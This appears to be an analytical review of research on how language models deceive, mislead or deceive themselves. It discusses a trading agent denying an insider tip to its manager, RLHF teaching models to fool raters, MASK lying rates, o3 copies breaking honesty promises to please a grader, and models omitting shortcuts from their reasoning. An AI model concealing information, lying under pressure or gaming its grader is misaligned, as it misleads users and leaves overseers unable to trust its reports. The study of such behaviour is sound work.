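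A language model can also give a false answer by chance, because it scores the possible next words and often picks among the better ones at random. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. They sometimes gave the false answer even though they had scored the true one higher. In cases where the random choice could produce a false answer, it did so about one time in five. Such an answer is more like a slip of the tongue than a lie, and an investigator can identify it by checking the scores or repeating the question many times.

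The experiment that bears most directly on intention involves Alpha, an automated trader that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha then has to say whether it received any non-public information before the announcement. In some versions, its manager, Amy, already knows about the tip, and in others she knows only what Alpha reports. When Amy did not know, the preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen.

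So the models favoured concealment more when it could work. This is good evidence that the misleading effect helped to produce the answer, for much the same reason as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. But the result depends heavily on wording. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A person determined to fool Amy would be less affected by the phrasing.

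Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. If this objective explained the concealment, adding it should have increased concealment when concealing protected the profits and reduced it when concealing forfeited them. In Gemma, with positively worded questions, adding the objective increased concealment by 12 points when concealing protected the profits, but also by 3 points when concealing forfeited them. The model may have been imitating a greedy trader rather than working out which choice would earn more. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models did not reliably register the payoffs in these versions.

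### Wrong answers about voting

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on how seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, answered questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

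Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a separate study which found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

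These look like cases of unintended misleading. If a chatbot gives a voter an old deadline, it misleads her, and Whaley's scheme would class the chatbot's own error as an illusion, because no motive explains it. There would be evidence of a motive if, for example, the deadlines it gives were mostly too late in districts that favour one party and mostly correct elsewhere. Even then, the bias might come from the chatbot's sources. The companies may still be careless, since a deadline is easy to check and a voter who misses it loses her vote.

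Across all the questions, including those about candidates, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 per cent contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. So 5.8 per cent of answers misled without a clear error, and a fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have missed slightly more than half of the faulty answers.

The services also left 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish unanswered, counting refusals and errors, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English. This may harm Spanish speakers as much as a misleading answer would, but it doesn't give them a false belief.

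### Training on approval

Unintended misleading can be systematic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension and programming questions. After the training, people approved a larger share of the answers, although the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming.

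Wen and colleagues called this unintended because the developers had not asked for it. It is also a clear example of functional deception, since the new style of answering persisted because it won approval from people who could not see the mistakes. It would be deliberate only if the model had also sought their approval and recognised that misleading them could win it, which these figures cannot show.

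In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth to language models. Their "bullshit index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between what a model privately estimates and what it asserts. Suppose an assistant is asked whether batteries are sound. An honest assistant says "sound" mostly when it thinks the battery is sound, so the correlation is strong and the index is near 0. An assistant that says "sound" equally often whatever it thinks has an index of 1. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because what it says still depends on what it thinks. Training on human feedback raised the index, which suggests that the training made the model more indifferent to the truth rather than more inclined to lie.

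### Lying under pressure

To show that a model lied, researchers have to establish what it believed. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this by asking about the same fact in two settings. In one, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In the other, they ask about the fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions, since a model that believes something should give consistent answers. If the neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers vary, they conclude that the model has no belief about the fact.

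This method separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a false statistic is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Among ten leading models in March 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

Newer scores are much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top model has an honesty score of 96.28 per cent, compared with 72.27 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the score counts every response that isn't a lie as honest, including evasive answers and cases with no clear belief. According to Scale Labs, these make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses. If that holds for the top model, only about 61 to 71 per cent of its responses plainly state its belief.

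Grading errors also matter more now that some models lie less than 5 per cent of the time. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their automatic grading agreed with them on 86.4 per cent. That was accurate enough to distinguish a model that lied in 27 per cent of cases from one that lied in 63 per cent. If the grading is no better today, its errors could be larger than the differences between the models that rarely lie.

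The scores of xAI's Grok models show how much a measured rate of deception depends on the definition of lying. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". According to The Decoder, the deception rate on MASK was 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 46 to 49 per cent for the two versions of Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6, but these figures come from a revised test that no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The models may also have become more honest, but measuring by how much would require grading the older models' answers by the new rule.

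The revision is reasonable in principle, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But someone who asks a model to play a press officer may publish the result to readers who do not know the model was playing a part. The user then deceives those readers, and the model has knowingly helped.

In the notation used for the battery case, MASK measures whether the assistant says that the battery is sound, C_ab(s), and whether it believes the opposite, B_a(¬s). It does not measure the intention, I_a(B_b(s)). Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement could plausibly fool somebody, and assumed the intention. That assumption is usually fair for people but less secure for a model, which may say something false because it was prompted to, regardless of what anyone then believes.

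### What a model acts on

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models try to do what their developers want or to please the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. These two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by changing what the models believed. They took saved copies of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In the documents for one version, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In those for the other version, these preferences are reversed.

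Each version then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task:

| Copy of o3 | Thinks the grader rewards finishing | Thinks the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Breaks the promise 40% of the time | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | Breaks the promise 87% of the time | 9% | 78 points |

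The late copy was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, not just more suggestible in general. In related coding tests, documents about the differing wishes of users and developers had a fairly steady effect throughout training, while the grader's influence grew.

Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs about a grader's preferences into the models because a model that reads about those preferences in a prompt may not believe what it reads, or may suspect a test. This makes the experiment better evidence about motives than one that only assigns the model a role.

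The results are weaker evidence of deception because they show why the late copy broke its promise, but not that it intended the supervisor to believe anything false. Someone who openly breaks a promise has deceived nobody, unless they never meant to keep it. To test for deception, researchers could combine this method with Shkolnikov's and also vary whether the supervisor already knows that the model has broken its promise. If the model admitted the breach to a supervisor who knew about it but denied it to one who didn't, and did so mainly when it thought the grader rewarded finishing, that would be evidence of both a motive and an intention to mislead.

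### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text sometimes resembles self-deception. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give models certain tendencies, then instructed them not to act on those tendencies. The models often wrote plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the possible harm. Most leading models could detect this motivated reasoning when they read it. Smaller models missed some of it, and in rare cases it persuaded them.

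The biased reasoning counts as self-deception only if it produces or sustains a false belief in the model that wrote it. But the model may have settled on its answer first and written the justification afterwards. Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* describes a model that gave an elaborate explanation of why it suspected someone of a crime, although measurements showed that it had selected suspects by race. In one of Shkolnikov's 2026 experiments, models explained a choice that a random process had made, so the reasons they gave could not have caused it. Psychologists call this confabulation in people, and it needs no motive.

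To distinguish the two, one could replace the biased reasoning with a balanced version and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning probably influenced the answer. The payoff test for self-deceiving programs, which varies the rewards but not the evidence, would also help. Howe and Carroll's results are consistent with training having produced a motivated bias, but they do not establish that the models believed the justifications they gave.

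Training could also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. If developers try to discourage shortcuts but mistakenly penalise what the model writes about them, the model may mention shortcuts less often while still taking them. This is a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Such a model's silence would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the model had used no shortcut. It would be functional deception if it escaped the penalty because the grader took it as a sign of proper work, since training would then have preserved the silence because it misled the grader. If the grader merely reacted to certain words, misleading anyone would be a side effect.

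The silence would be deliberate deception if the model left out the shortcuts to hide them from readers, and self-deception if it had come to regard the shortcuts as proper solutions because it benefited from doing so. The developers could test for self-deception by showing the model the same work in a separate conversation and asking whether it contained a shortcut. If the model readily identified one, it was probably not deceiving itself, though it might still have omitted the shortcut out of habit. Without such evidence, unintended misleading is the safest label because it requires the fewest assumptions about the model's beliefs or goals.

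### Whether models have beliefs and intentions

A sceptic could object that none of these labels fits, because a language model only continues text. Shkolnikov accepts that models can contain something like beliefs and that a listener's ignorance can influence their answers, but doubts that a deceptive objective has ever been a model's own, since the prompt or the training data could always have supplied it. In the story about Alpha, for example, explicitly giving the trader a cover story rather than only a motive raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out someone else's misleading script, and knows of no experiment that rules this explanation out.

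This is a good reason not to conclude that models have developed deceptive aims of their own, but it does not show that they never deceive. A salesman who follows his manager's script deceives the buyer if he knows the script is false and uses it to fool her, but misleads her in good faith if he believes it. The script's origin affects how much blame he deserves, not whether he deceived her. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system.

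Those who prefer functional tests reply that nobody has to settle whether a model has a mind. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Shi and colleagues require only functional evidence of an objective. An article in IEEE Spectrum argued that AI agents without a theory of mind or an understanding of deception could learn to hide information or give false information to achieve a goal.

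The functional reply seems sufficient for choosing between Whaley's categories, which depend on what a speaker believed and what it was trying to do. Both affect behaviour in ways researchers can test. The reply does not settle whether a model is conscious or can be blamed, and it works only if the tests give stable results. If a model's answers about a battery change whenever the question is reworded, the model may have no belief about the battery to contradict, in which case its statement is closer to bullshit than to a lie.

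For the same reason, it is safer to apply a category to a model's behaviour in a particular kind of situation than to the model as a whole. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking this way, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Alpha's different responses to positive and negative wording suggest that intentions to deceive may vary between situations in the same way.

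The table below lists the evidence that would place a false or misleading output in each category. Functional deception is an additional label because it can apply alongside the others. One output may also belong in two rows, as when a chatbot makes an honest mistake and passes it on to a voter.

| Category | What investigators have to establish | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Nearest example |
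|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | The model does not believe what it conveys, and conveys it so that someone else will believe it | It consistently gives a different answer in neutral settings, and it misleads less when the listener already knows the truth | The false answer is a rare random choice, or stays the same whatever the listener knows | Alpha's denials to Amy |
| Unintended misleading | The output causes a false belief that the model did not aim to cause | It gives the same answer in neutral settings and relies on it in other tasks, or the false belief is only a side effect | It corrects the answer when misleading no longer pays | Outdated voting deadlines |
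| Functional deception (additional label) | Training preserved the behaviour because it misled someone | The behaviour grows when raters cannot check answers and fades after retraining with raters who can | It is equally common without that training | Wrong answers that became more convincing after training on human approval |
| Self-deception | A motive biases how the model treats evidence, and this produces or sustains its own false belief | Its estimate changes with randomly assigned payoffs while the evidence stays the same, and it acts on that estimate later | It gives or uses the correct estimate elsewhere, or wrote its reasons only after settling on an answer | Justifications for breaking instructions, if the model believes them |
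| Illusion | The model is wrong, and no motive explains the error | Better information corrects it, and payoffs make no difference | The errors mostly favour whatever training or the current task rewards | A chatbot's own mistake about a deadline |
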